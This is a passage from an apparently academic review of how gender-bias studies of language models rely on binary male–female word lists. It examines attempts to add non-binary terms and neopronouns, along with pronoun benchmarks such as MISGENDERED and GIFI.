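Nearly all the gender lists in these studies have one male and one female column. They contain no words for non-binary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, so the scores don't measure bias against them. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey in which more than 93 per cent of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology treated gender as binary.

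### Reasons for keeping two columns

Yang and colleagues write in a footnote that gender identity need not be limited to male and female. They say they used a binary setting for their experiments and to follow earlier studies. One of those studies, *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), supplied ADEPT's gender pairs and left non-binary gender to future work.

Görge and colleagues also recognise non-binary genders, but chose two categories for "practicability and comparability" with a mostly binary literature. Comparability is an advantage because a method that uses different groups is hard to judge against published scores. But each new binary study also gives later researchers more reason to use only two categories.

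Practicability is a less convincing reason for leaving out non-binary gender, since the same team made lists for five religions and three age groups. They even kept middle age, although few words for it survived the human check. They wanted a small number of categories that would cover most people, but they gave Judaism its own list. Jews make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so a group's small size can't have been the only obstacle.

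Saravanan and colleagues attributed their binary design to a lack of data about other genders, and Veloso and Schütze note that models rarely predict neutral pronouns. This scarcity makes measurement difficult, but a study of bias might also want to report it. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that a binary design contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, though they do record how often a model prefers a third answer, "they" or "person", to the male and female ones.

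### The formulas work for three groups

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues concede that a binary design could harm people outside the two groups, but add that all parts of ADEPT extend directly to "any number of dimensions". This is true of the formulas, because ADEPT's bias loss sums the divergence between every two groups, and adding a third gender only increases the number of comparisons from one to three.

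In the earlier example with two neutral words, the male average had shares of 0.73 for "engineer" and 0.27 for "nurse", and the female average had the reverse. Suppose a third average is equally far from both words, so its shares are 0.5 each. The male–female comparison still adds 0.11 to the loss, and the two new comparisons add about 0.03 each, for a total of 0.17.

But a third average could also have equal shares because the model has learned almost nothing about the words being averaged. Training would then pull the male and female rows towards an uninformative row, and the loss would fall without the model learning anything about non-binary people.

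Researchers can also extend the gender direction, because Bolukbasi and colleagues defined their method for sets of two or more words. They subtract the average of a set from each word in it. This leaves two opposite vectors on a single line for a pair, and three vectors that add up to zero, and so span at most two dimensions, for a set of three. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions across all the sets, and the researcher decides how many to keep.

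In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) applied this to race and religion, with three groups each. They used word2vec embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. Neutralising and equalising brought the average cosine distance between words for groups and stereotypes closer to the ideal of 1, from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's objection to this measure also applies to these results.

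Manzini and colleagues list gender among the attributes with more than two categories, but they took their gender words from the binary lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Caliskan and colleagues. They also point out that with three or more groups, the length of a word's projection shows how strong its bias is but not which group it favours, whereas a word's position on a male–female line shows which gender it favours.

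### Trying to fill the column

ADEPT's attribute words must belong to one group only and match their partners in concept and form. Here are five ordinary pairs with candidates for a non-binary column:

| Male | Female | Neutral term | Coined word | Identity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | she | they | xe, ze | none |
| uncle | aunt | "relative", which is too broad | pibling | none |
| father | mother | parent | none in general use | none |
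| sir | madam | none | "Mx.", but only before a name | none |
| male | female | none | none | non-binary, genderqueer |

"Parent" fails the exclusivity condition in a non-binary column, just as it does in the male one. If it were in both the non-binary column and the neutral list, the non-binary average in ADEPT would be artificially close to the neutral word "parent", because that average would be partly computed from "parent".

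"They" has a similar problem. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), people use singular "they" both for someone outside the male-female binary and for someone whose gender is unknown or unspecified. In "someone left their umbrella", for example, "their" doesn't indicate the owner's gender. "They" is also the ordinary plural, so most sentences that contain it aren't about non-binary people.

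"Pibling", a blend of "parent" and "sibling", matches "uncle" and "aunt" in concept and form. It isn't exclusive to non-binary people, because it can mean any sibling of a parent, including an uncle. It is also very rare, and ADEPT drops words that appear in fewer than 30 sentences.

Neopronouns, which people coined as alternatives to "he" and "she", are more common than "pibling" but still scarce. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which had 4.5 billion tokens:

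| Word | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| he | over 15 million |
| they | 4.9 million |
| she | 4.8 million |
| ze | 7,400 |
| xe | 4,500 |
| ey | 2,900 |

Even the small counts for these neopronouns are too high, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" was mostly a Polish word for "that". The nearest neighbours of "xe" in a GloVe embedding were fragments such as "gtx" and "py".

ADEPT also requires equal numbers of sentences within a row, so this scarcity reduces the number of sentences in the other columns too. If a corpus had 40 usable sentences with "xe", the method would keep only 40 each for "he" and "she". Yang and colleagues had 44,683 sentences for each of their two genders.

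"Genderqueer", which describes a gender outside the categories of male and female, fits reasonably well beside the adjectives "male" and "female". It can't fill the other rows because it doesn't name a role, as "uncle" does. Replacing "uncle" in "My uncle is a teacher" gives the ungrammatical "My genderqueer is a teacher". "My genderqueer relative is a teacher" is grammatical, but it draws attention to gender in a way that "uncle" doesn't.

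Exclusivity may be too strict a test, since even "he" and "she" don't pass it perfectly. As Dev and colleagues explain, some non-binary people use "he" or "she", some use several sets of pronouns, and not everyone who uses "they" is non-binary. *MISGENDERED* (2023) adds that using a neopronoun doesn't imply a non-binary identity. Under a looser test based on whom a word usually refers to, "he" would pass, and so would "xe" where it is used as a pronoun, but "they" and "parent" would still fail.

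### What a male–female direction can't register

Suppose that word vectors had only two coordinates. The first separates male from female, and the second covers whatever separates "nonbinary" from both "man" and "woman". The numbers are invented:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 |
| woman | −1 | 0 |
| nonbinary | 0 | 3 |
| table | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the word vectors for "man" and "woman" differ only in their first coordinate, so the gender direction computed from them is that coordinate. "Nonbinary" and "table" both score zero on it, although only "nonbinary" names a gender. A method that neutralises words along this direction would leave both unchanged. If "nonbinary" were close to insulting words because of the second coordinate, the method would not change that.

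Adding "nonbinary" to the set gives a second dimension. The average of the three words is (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves

man: (1, −1), woman: (−1, −1), nonbinary: (0, 2)

The squares add up to 2 for the first coordinate and 6 for the second. Principal component analysis would therefore return the second coordinate as its first component, with 75 per cent of the variation. A researcher who kept only that component would lose the difference between male and female.

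Keeping two components solves that problem, but the new component may not represent gender. It could instead separate rare words from common ones, since their vectors tend to differ. Similarly, when Sedoc and Ungar added Mary–John to man–woman, the first component separated names from nouns.

Dev and colleagues' cosine similarities from GloVe show how misleading a value near zero can be:

| Occupation | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "nonbinary" |
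|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.037 |
| nurse | 0.616 | 0.746 | 0.129 |
| engineer | 0.551 | 0.409 | −0.243 |
| stylist | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.015 |

"Man" and "woman" are both close to "doctor", presumably because all three words concern people. "Nonbinary" is not close to any of the four occupations. This could mean that the embedding has no occupational stereotypes about non-binary people, but it could equally mean that it hardly connects the word with people who have jobs. Dev and colleagues conclude that occupational stereotypes are not the main bias against non-binary people, so extending the usual list of professions to a third gender could miss more important biases.

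### Neutral terms as a third group

The easiest way to fill a third column is with neutral terms, which are common and familiar. You and colleagues do this in their 2026 study of neurons. Their lexicon has 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, including these:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | he, himself | she, herself | they, themselves |
| Titles | sir, mr | madam, ms | no row |
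| Family | father, uncle, nephew | mother, aunt, niece | parent, sibling, spouse |
| Occupations | fireman, salesman | firewoman, saleswoman | firefighter, salesperson, manager, worker |
| Other | landlord, bachelor | landlady, bachelorette | student, citizen, leader |

The neutral column has no words for a parent's sibling or a sibling's child. You et al. instructed a language model to rewrite sentences in neutral form by replacing "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative", which also covers cousins and grandparents. They replaced "bride" and "groom" with "betrothed", which describes people before the wedding.

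Many of the neutral terms, such as "manager" and "student", would be on the neutral list in a study like ADEPT. The lexicon has "themselves" but not the singular "themself", and it has no neopronouns or identity terms.

None of this is a fault if the aim is to study inclusive wording, such as "firefighter" in place of "fireman", which is largely what You and colleagues set out to do. But they instructed the model to make each sentence "gender-neutral and non-binary", as if these were the same. "The firefighter finished their shift" leaves the person's gender open without describing them as non-binary.

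To test the neurons they had found, You and colleagues asked two models to rewrite sentences in a target form while they switched off the neurons for the other two categories. If the method worked, the share of words from the target category should stay the same or rise. The changes, in percentage points, were small:

| Model and dataset | Feminine target | Masculine target | Neutral target |
|---|---|---|---|
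| Qwen 2.5, larger dataset | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, smaller dataset | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, larger dataset | +0.89 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, smaller dataset | +0.10 | +0.76 | 0.00 |

The share rose in every feminine and masculine test but in only one of the four neutral tests. You and colleagues acknowledge that some of the selected neurons may not be specific to gender, especially in the neutral category. The mixed word list is a plausible cause, because a neuron that responds to "manager", "worker" and "employee" may simply respond to jobs. The word counts can't be used to check this, because they also include every plural "they" as a neutral term.

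### Neopronouns as a third group

Neopronouns fit the grammar better. "Xe" can replace "he" or "she" in a sentence, and when used as a pronoun, it rarely refers to someone who uses only "he" or "she". *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses "co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze" as a third list alongside the male and female words. It tests masked language models, which predict hidden words, as BERT does.

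Most of the models showed little or no bias between the neopronouns and either gender. The ALBERT family was the exception, with small to medium bias against neopronouns but none between male and female words. In general, larger models had more bias between male and female words but less bias involving neopronouns.

The study suggests that the models probably lack adequate representation of non-binary gender. If a model hasn't learned what "xe" means, it is unlikely to associate the word with any personality trait, so a low score may reflect that gap. Some of the five words also have more common uses. "Co" is short for "company", and "vi" is a Roman numeral.

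When using a list of neopronouns, it is therefore best to check that the model processes them as pronouns. Even then, the list would cover only pronouns, with no counterpart for "uncle" or "father". It would also leave out the many non-binary people who use "they", "he" or "she".

### Identity terms measured separately

Another option is to leave the male–female pairs unchanged and run a separate test on words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". These words refer to non-binary people more directly than "they" or "parent" does, and the test can check for the specific prejudices this group faces.

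Dev and colleagues used WEAT to measure how close binary and non-binary terms were to pleasant and unpleasant words. They chose identity terms because the vectors for neopronouns were too poor. The score was 0.916, which they considered large. "Man" was close to "good" and "great", while "transman" was close to "dishonest" and "careless".

The figure needs some caution because non-binary terms are far rarer than "man" and "woman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that such differences in frequency can distort WEAT. The non-binary set also included "transman", although many trans men are men, not non-binary.

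Hafner and colleagues tested 16 open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, by measuring how likely each was to continue a phrase with a given word. In one test, they used phrases such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and 110 illnesses as possible continuations. Compared with "a man", terms for transgender and gender-diverse people consistently made mental illnesses more likely relative to physical ones, while "a woman" did so in only some of the models. A score that only ranges from male to female would not show this pattern.

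They also checked whether the models treat identity terms as words for people. After phrases such as "The person who has testosterone is", they compared each term with 47 random nouns for non-human things, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". Several models gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the typical random noun, even though the noun makes the sentence ungrammatical. Part of the gap may arise because models split rare words into pieces and the method multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces. The random nouns were 9 to 13 letters long, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

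Identity terms such as "agender" can't be used to swap words in ordinary sentences, because those sentences seldom state anyone's gender so explicitly. Combining the terms in one list also hides their differences. A genderfluid person's gender changes over time, while an agender person has none. Dev and colleagues warn that treating all non-binary genders as a "monolithic third category" is counterproductive and that non-binary people perceive it as harmful.

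### Dropping the pairs

The remaining option is to give each group whatever words it has, without requiring partners. WEAT and simple counts already work this way. Even the gender direction doesn't need complete rows, because Manzini and colleagues' version accepts sets of different sizes. A researcher could combine (he, she, xe) with (uncle, aunt) and (father, mother) without inventing a non-binary counterpart to "uncle" and "aunt".

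The disadvantage of giving up pairing is that there are no partners to cancel out unwanted differences. If the male and female lists contain family words and the non-binary list doesn't, comparing their averages will pick up family as well as gender. In the version with unequal sets, the method would learn about non-binary gender only from the few complete rows. If only the pronoun row had three words, the quirks of "xe" would determine the result for non-binary gender.

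Dev and colleagues question whether language models should represent gender as discrete categories at all, because gender can be fluid. A bias measure still needs categories to compare, so their argument is more useful as a warning about what the list's columns leave out than as a method.

### Uterus, prostate and pregnancy

Treating gender as binary also affects words that are not about non-binary people. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated "uterus" as arguably gender-specific and wrote that only women nurse babies. They also reported that their debiasing method preserved the analogy between ovarian and prostate cancer, which they considered appropriate.

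Hafner and colleagues object that the cancer analogy confuses sex with gender. It implies that a person with ovaries can't be "he" and that a person with a prostate can't be "she", which is false for many transgender people. Defining womanhood by the ability to conceive also excludes cisgender women who can't have children. The same criticism applies to "pregnant" on Marin-Llobet and colleagues' female list, because some trans men and non-binary people become pregnant.

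Bartl and Leavy consider "menopause" a neutral word, since not everyone who goes through it identifies as a woman. Their program labelled it female because dictionaries define it in terms of women, and they call such definitions a possible form of trans-exclusionary bias.

The argument for treating these words as gendered is that most people with a uterus are women, and most writing about the organ reflects this. A model that lost this connection would understand medical text less well. But the connection is a strong tendency, whereas "uncle" is male by definition. A system that treats the connection as certain could make wrong assumptions about a transgender patient's body.

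Hafner and colleagues found that larger models link sex characteristics to gender more strongly. They gave the models ten phrases about sex characteristics, such as having a prostate or XX chromosomes, and scored how strongly each model favored the conventional answer over the alternatives. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest model, a version of T5, to 3.22 for Mixtral, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

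Some of that score arises because "a man" is more likely than "genderqueer" to follow almost any phrase, whether or not the phrase mentions anatomy. A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the phrase. In most cases, "a man" was more likely after a male characteristic than after the matching female one, and this pattern was more consistent in larger models.

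Leaving "uterus" off both the female and neutral lists is safest. If it were on the female list, every mention of the organ would count as a mention of a woman, and if it were on the neutral list, debiasing would try to remove its link to women, which is usually correct. The word is still useful in a separate test like that of Hafner and colleagues, which checks whether a model treats everyone with a uterus as a woman.

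## Surveys and model tests of what binary lists leave out

Words for a non-binary column are hard to find, but leaving the column out may still do harm. Researchers have studied the possible harm by counting how published studies treat gender, asking non-binary people, and testing how models use pronouns.

### How studies treat gender

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, examined 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP). They collected the first 126 in mid-2020, mostly from the bibliography of an earlier survey. In September 2021 they searched three databases for "gender", "bias" and "NLP", found 90 more papers, rejected five and drew 50 of the rest at random. They read each paper to see how it defined gender and what it used to represent gender in the data. A paper could fall into several categories:

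| | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only men and women | 118 | 41 |
| Works with more than two genders | 1 | 4 |
| Includes transgender people | 1 | 7 |
| Never clearly defines gender | 62 | 24 |
| Uses unmatched lists of gendered words | 31 | 15 |
| Uses matched word pairs | 26 | 9 |

The share of papers that treated gender as binary fell from 94 per cent in the first round to 82 per cent in the second. Part of the fall may come from a change in how Devinney and colleagues selected papers. Hafner and colleagues cite a figure of more than 93 per cent for all 176 papers, but that figure is for the first round only. The two rounds together give 159 of 176, or 90 per cent. Nine papers in the second round recognised more than two genders, but more than half of those had trouble doing so in practice, for example because they had few non-binary participants.

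Gamboa and colleagues made a similar count for 106 papers on multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024. They searched titles and abstracts in five collections for terms such as "bias", "fair" or "harm" together with "multilingual" or the name of a language, then removed papers about other kinds of bias, such as statistical bias. They labelled the papers themselves, using categories adapted from earlier surveys, and report that they rarely disagreed.

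Of the 106 papers, 72 (67.9 per cent) used only male and female terms to represent gender, 18 (17.0 per cent) covered non-binary identities and 8 (7.5 per cent) covered transgender identities. Only 92 of the 106 papers studied sexism. If all the counted papers are among those 92, the shares are 78, 20 and 9 per cent.

Both surveys may miss relevant work. Hafner and colleagues point out that researchers usually label studies of bias against people who aren't cisgender as LGBTQIA+ research and discuss them separately. A search for "gender" and "bias" may not find these studies, so Devinney and colleagues' count describes the literature on gender bias better than it describes the whole field. Neither count measures how treating gender as binary affects people.

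### What non-binary people reported

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people in 2021, recruiting them through social media and mailing lists at universities and other organisations. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and every question was optional. Sixteen respondents used "they", five used "she", three used "he" and one used "xe". Six used more than one set of pronouns.

Respondents tried public demonstrations of three kinds of program. One marks names of people, places and organisations in a text, one works out which words refer to the same person or thing, and one translates. The researchers then asked whether each could have undesirable outcomes for non-binary people, without suggesting any. Sixteen of the 19 said yes for each of the first two, and 17 said yes for translation. Their examples included these:

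- A name recogniser may miss names that non-binary people choose, such as a single letter or a word from nature. An employer's screening program could then reject an application for having no name.
- When one sentence introduced a footballer called Alice Smith and the next described how many goals "they" had scored, the program linked "they" to the team. A similar program that counts citations could undercount a researcher who uses "xe".
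- A translation program may choose "he" or "she" for a person whose pronoun in the original has no gender. If it put masculine terms in a medical record, a doctor might not ask a non-binary patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

Respondents also rated severity from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a noticeable negative effect on people's lives. They rated representational harm, which means portraying a group badly or leaving it out, separately from allocational harm, which means denying people resources or opportunities. This table shows how many chose 4 or 5:

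| Program | Representational harm | Allocational harm |
|---|---|---|
| Name recognition | 4 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| Linking words to the same person | 9 of 17 | 7 of 14 |
| Translation | 11 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

The sample is too small and too uniform for these numbers to represent non-binary people in general. All the respondents knew about AI, all but two were white, and 12 lived in the United States. Even with a random sample, 16 out of 19 would be compatible with anything from about 62 to 94 per cent of the population. Respondents were also asked what could happen, not how often it does, so the survey is more useful as a list of possible harms than as a measure of how common they are. Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether their questions worked.

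Most of the harms on that list are either misgendering (using a gendered word that doesn't match the person's gender) or erasure (failing to recognise non-binary people at all). Paired word lists measure associations, so even a complete third column wouldn't show whether a program can link "they" to Alice Smith.

### Pronouns in GloVe and BERT

Dev and colleagues also tested two older models. In GloVe, "they" had meaningful neighbours, unlike "xe" and "ze", but the nearest were "their", "them", "but", "while" and "being", none of which suggests a single person. The average similarity to occupation words was 0.51 for "he", 0.50 for "she", 0.40 for "they" and −0.05 for "xe".

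BERT's vectors depend on context, so it could in principle separate singular "they" from plural "they". To test this, the researchers hid the pronouns in sentences and trained BERT to label each one as singular or plural. After training on "he" and plural "they", it correctly labelled 83.3 per cent of new sentences with plural "they". After training on singular and plural "they", the figure was 67.7 per cent, so the two senses of "they" are harder to tell apart than "he" and plural "they".

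In another test, BERT was given a sentence such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment" and predicted the masked first word of the next sentence. It predicted the matching pronoun 86 per cent of the time when the first sentence used "his", 79 per cent for "her" and 52 per cent for "their". It never predicted "xe" for "xir" or "ze" for "zir".

### Tests with declared pronouns

*MISGENDERED*, from 2023, turned this idea into a much larger test. Each item states a person's pronouns, such as xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself for Aamari, and then leaves a gap in a sentence about that person. The model has to choose from 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. The 3.8 million items cover five grammatical forms and 500 first names.

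The 19 models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, were right 75.9 per cent of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2 per cent for "they" and 7.7 per cent for neopronouns. Random choice among 11 options would be right about 9 per cent of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. This suggests that the models preferred familiar pronouns even when the text had just stated different ones, since lack of knowledge alone would produce a score near chance.

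The models were most accurate with "they" and neopronouns when the first name was unisex. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped, but accuracy on neopronouns reached only 64.7 per cent even with 20 examples.

*Do They Understand Them?* repeated the test in August 2025 with five newer models. The neopronoun columns below are averages of its results for the eight sets:

| Model | "He" and "she" | "They" | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples in the prompt |
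|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92.2% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.4% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

The gap had disappeared for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The study's discussion states that leading models still struggle with neopronouns such as "xe", but in its results GPT-4o scored 96 per cent on that pronoun and Claude scored 100 per cent.

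DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with non-binary language, because it scored even lower on "he" and "she". The researchers suggest the cause was less English training text. It seems more likely that the model misinterpreted the task, since a few examples raised its accuracy on neopronouns from 31 to 89 per cent.

Qwen-Turbo's accuracy depended strongly on the pronoun's grammatical form. Across all the pronouns, it was right 91 per cent of the time for subject forms, such as "she" or "xe", but only 34 per cent for possessives that stand alone, such as "hers" or "xyrs". A list with only subject forms would miss this weakness.

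The re-test also included a reverse task, in which the model had to classify a person as male, female or non-binary from a sentence containing a name and a pronoun. GPT-4o was right 99 per cent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet was right 99 per cent of the time on neopronouns, but it gave the expected answer only 42 per cent of the time when a person with a female name was called "he".

This task's answer key is questionable because it accepts only "non-binary" for anyone called "xe", although using a neopronoun doesn't imply a non-binary identity. A model that took this into account would have no correct option to choose.

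### Tests without a declaration

People don't always state their pronouns before someone writes about them. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models on text that uses the same 11 sets of pronouns without announcing them. Their index is the average of seven scores, each between 0 and 1:

- One score measures how evenly a model keeps to the pronouns in the prompt when it continues a sentence.
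- Three measure whether the sentiment, toxicity and meaning of a continuation stay similar when the pronoun changes.
- Two measure how evenly the model uses different pronouns after prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" or "My friend likes running".
- One measures whether accuracy on mathematics problems stays the same when the pronouns change.

Here are four of the seven scores and the overall index for six models:

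| Model | Keeping to the pronoun | Similar meaning | Occupations | Mathematics | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

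The index is hard to interpret because it combines such different measures. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the 22 models at keeping to the pronoun, but its low occupation score helped put it behind the older Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got a better occupation score than any of the newer models in the table.

The formula for keeping to the pronoun adds another complication:

score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies / mean of the accuracies)

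A model with an accuracy of 0.1 for every pronoun would have a standard deviation of zero and a perfect score of 1, so the plain accuracies are more informative. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.75 across the 11 sets, GPT-4o 0.73 and GPT-2 0.22.

Shan and colleagues write that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 0.50 on neopronouns such as "ae" and "ze", which is hard to reconcile with the averages they report. Even with a perfect 1 on "he", "she" and "they", Claude would have needed to average about 0.66 on the eight neopronouns to reach its overall average of 0.75.

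Even so, 0.66 is well below the 98 per cent that the same model reached with declared pronouns. One reason is that the model writes freely here and may not use a pronoun. When a prompt described an auditor who would read a book "by emself", GPT-4o continued with "the auditor" and no pronoun. Shan and colleagues count this as a failure, although it misgenders nobody. Models also replaced pronouns to match a name. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed "his" to "her" for a writer called Sophia.

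When a prompt contained no pronoun, no model produced a neopronoun, and "they" was usually rare after occupations. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" in 72 per cent of these cases, "he" in 26 per cent and "they" in 2 per cent. Comparing only male and female words would show the lean towards "she" but not the near absence of "they".

The mathematics results are more encouraging. Strong models solved about as many problems with "xe" or "thon" as with "he", so unfamiliar pronouns rarely kept them from understanding the text.

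Shan and colleagues tested most of the commercial models between July and September 2024, and a few, including Claude 4 Sonnet, in May 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores in both studies may no longer describe current systems.

### Rare pronouns in fragments

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In byte pair encoding, a common method, the vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes and grows by repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often. Frequent words such as "she" end up as one token, while rare words often remain in pieces. For example, a tokeniser might divide "xyr" into "x" and "yr".

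Splitting a pronoun into pieces can make it harder to learn. The pieces also occur in unrelated words, so the model has to work out from context that "x" followed by "yr" is a pronoun. The model must also predict every piece correctly. For example, if it gives "x" a probability of 0.4 and then "yr" a probability of 0.5, "xyr" has a probability of 0.2. If "her" is a single token with a probability of 0.25, it would be more likely than "xyr", even though "x" was the most likely first token.

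The effect is clearest in BERT, whose vocabulary doesn't include "xe" or "ze". Dev and colleagues attribute its failure on these pronouns to their absence from the vocabulary. *Do They Understand Them?* also mentions splitting as a cause of poor performance but doesn't test this. Such a test would need two copies of a model trained on the same text, one that keeps neopronouns as whole tokens and one that splits them. Without it, we can't separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity, because tokenisers split these words because they are rare.

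The rarity of pronouns like "xe" could alone explain a lot. *MISGENDERED* reports that the training text of T5, one of the models it tests, contains 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of "xe".

### Are binary lists to blame?

In these tests, many models handled non-binary language worse than "he" and "she", although the best models of 2025 no longer did when the text stated a person's pronouns. The tests don't show that binary word lists caused the problem; GloVe learned its poor vectors for "xe" and "ze" from Wikipedia, before anyone applied a word list to it.

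Counterfactual data augmentation with a binary list could still make a model worse at handling pronouns such as "xe". It adds no copies of sentences with "xe", so they become a smaller share of the training text. To test this, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with a binary list and another with an extended list, then give both the same pronoun test. None of the pronoun tests described here made that comparison.

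Better evidence shows that a binary comparison can hide a problem. In the 2025 re-test, Qwen-Turbo scored 88.8 per cent on both "he" and "she" but 64.4 per cent on "they", so a researcher who tested only "he" and "she" would have found no difference. Word lists can miss bias in the same way, as with the ALBERT models, whose bias appeared only in comparisons with neopronouns.

Dev and colleagues' results also show that measured bias depends heavily on which non-binary words a researcher adds. Their WEAT score for pleasant and unpleasant associations was 0.916 with pronouns and other gender words together, 0.718 with the other words alone, and only 0.2 with pronouns alone. Someone who added only neopronouns to a binary list might have concluded that there was little bias.

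Dev and colleagues also computed gender directions in GloVe from 12 binary words, from 12 non-binary pronouns, and from all 24. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the combined direction was 1.48 for the binary direction and 1.93 for the non-binary one. They concluded that the combined direction mostly follows binary gender.

Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which end comes first, so the sign of the cosine is arbitrary and the larger distance may indicate the closer line. Distances of 1.48 and 1.93 correspond to cosines of −0.48 and −0.93. If each set yields a single line, the combined line is about 61 degrees from the binary one and only 22 degrees from the non-binary one. The combined line would then mostly reflect the rare pronouns, which would fit Dev and colleagues' suspicion that it reflects word frequency more than gender. Adding words to a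 binary list can therefore change what it measures without making it a better measure of gender.

Calado argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that the problem goes beyond the number of columns. She says methods based on word vectors treat bias as either present or absent and take symmetry between genders as the ideal. Her criticism is theoretical, but it also applies to some measures with more than two groups. Shan and colleagues' occupation score includes neopronouns but still treats equal shares as ideal, so a model would have to write "thon" as often as "she" for a perfect score.
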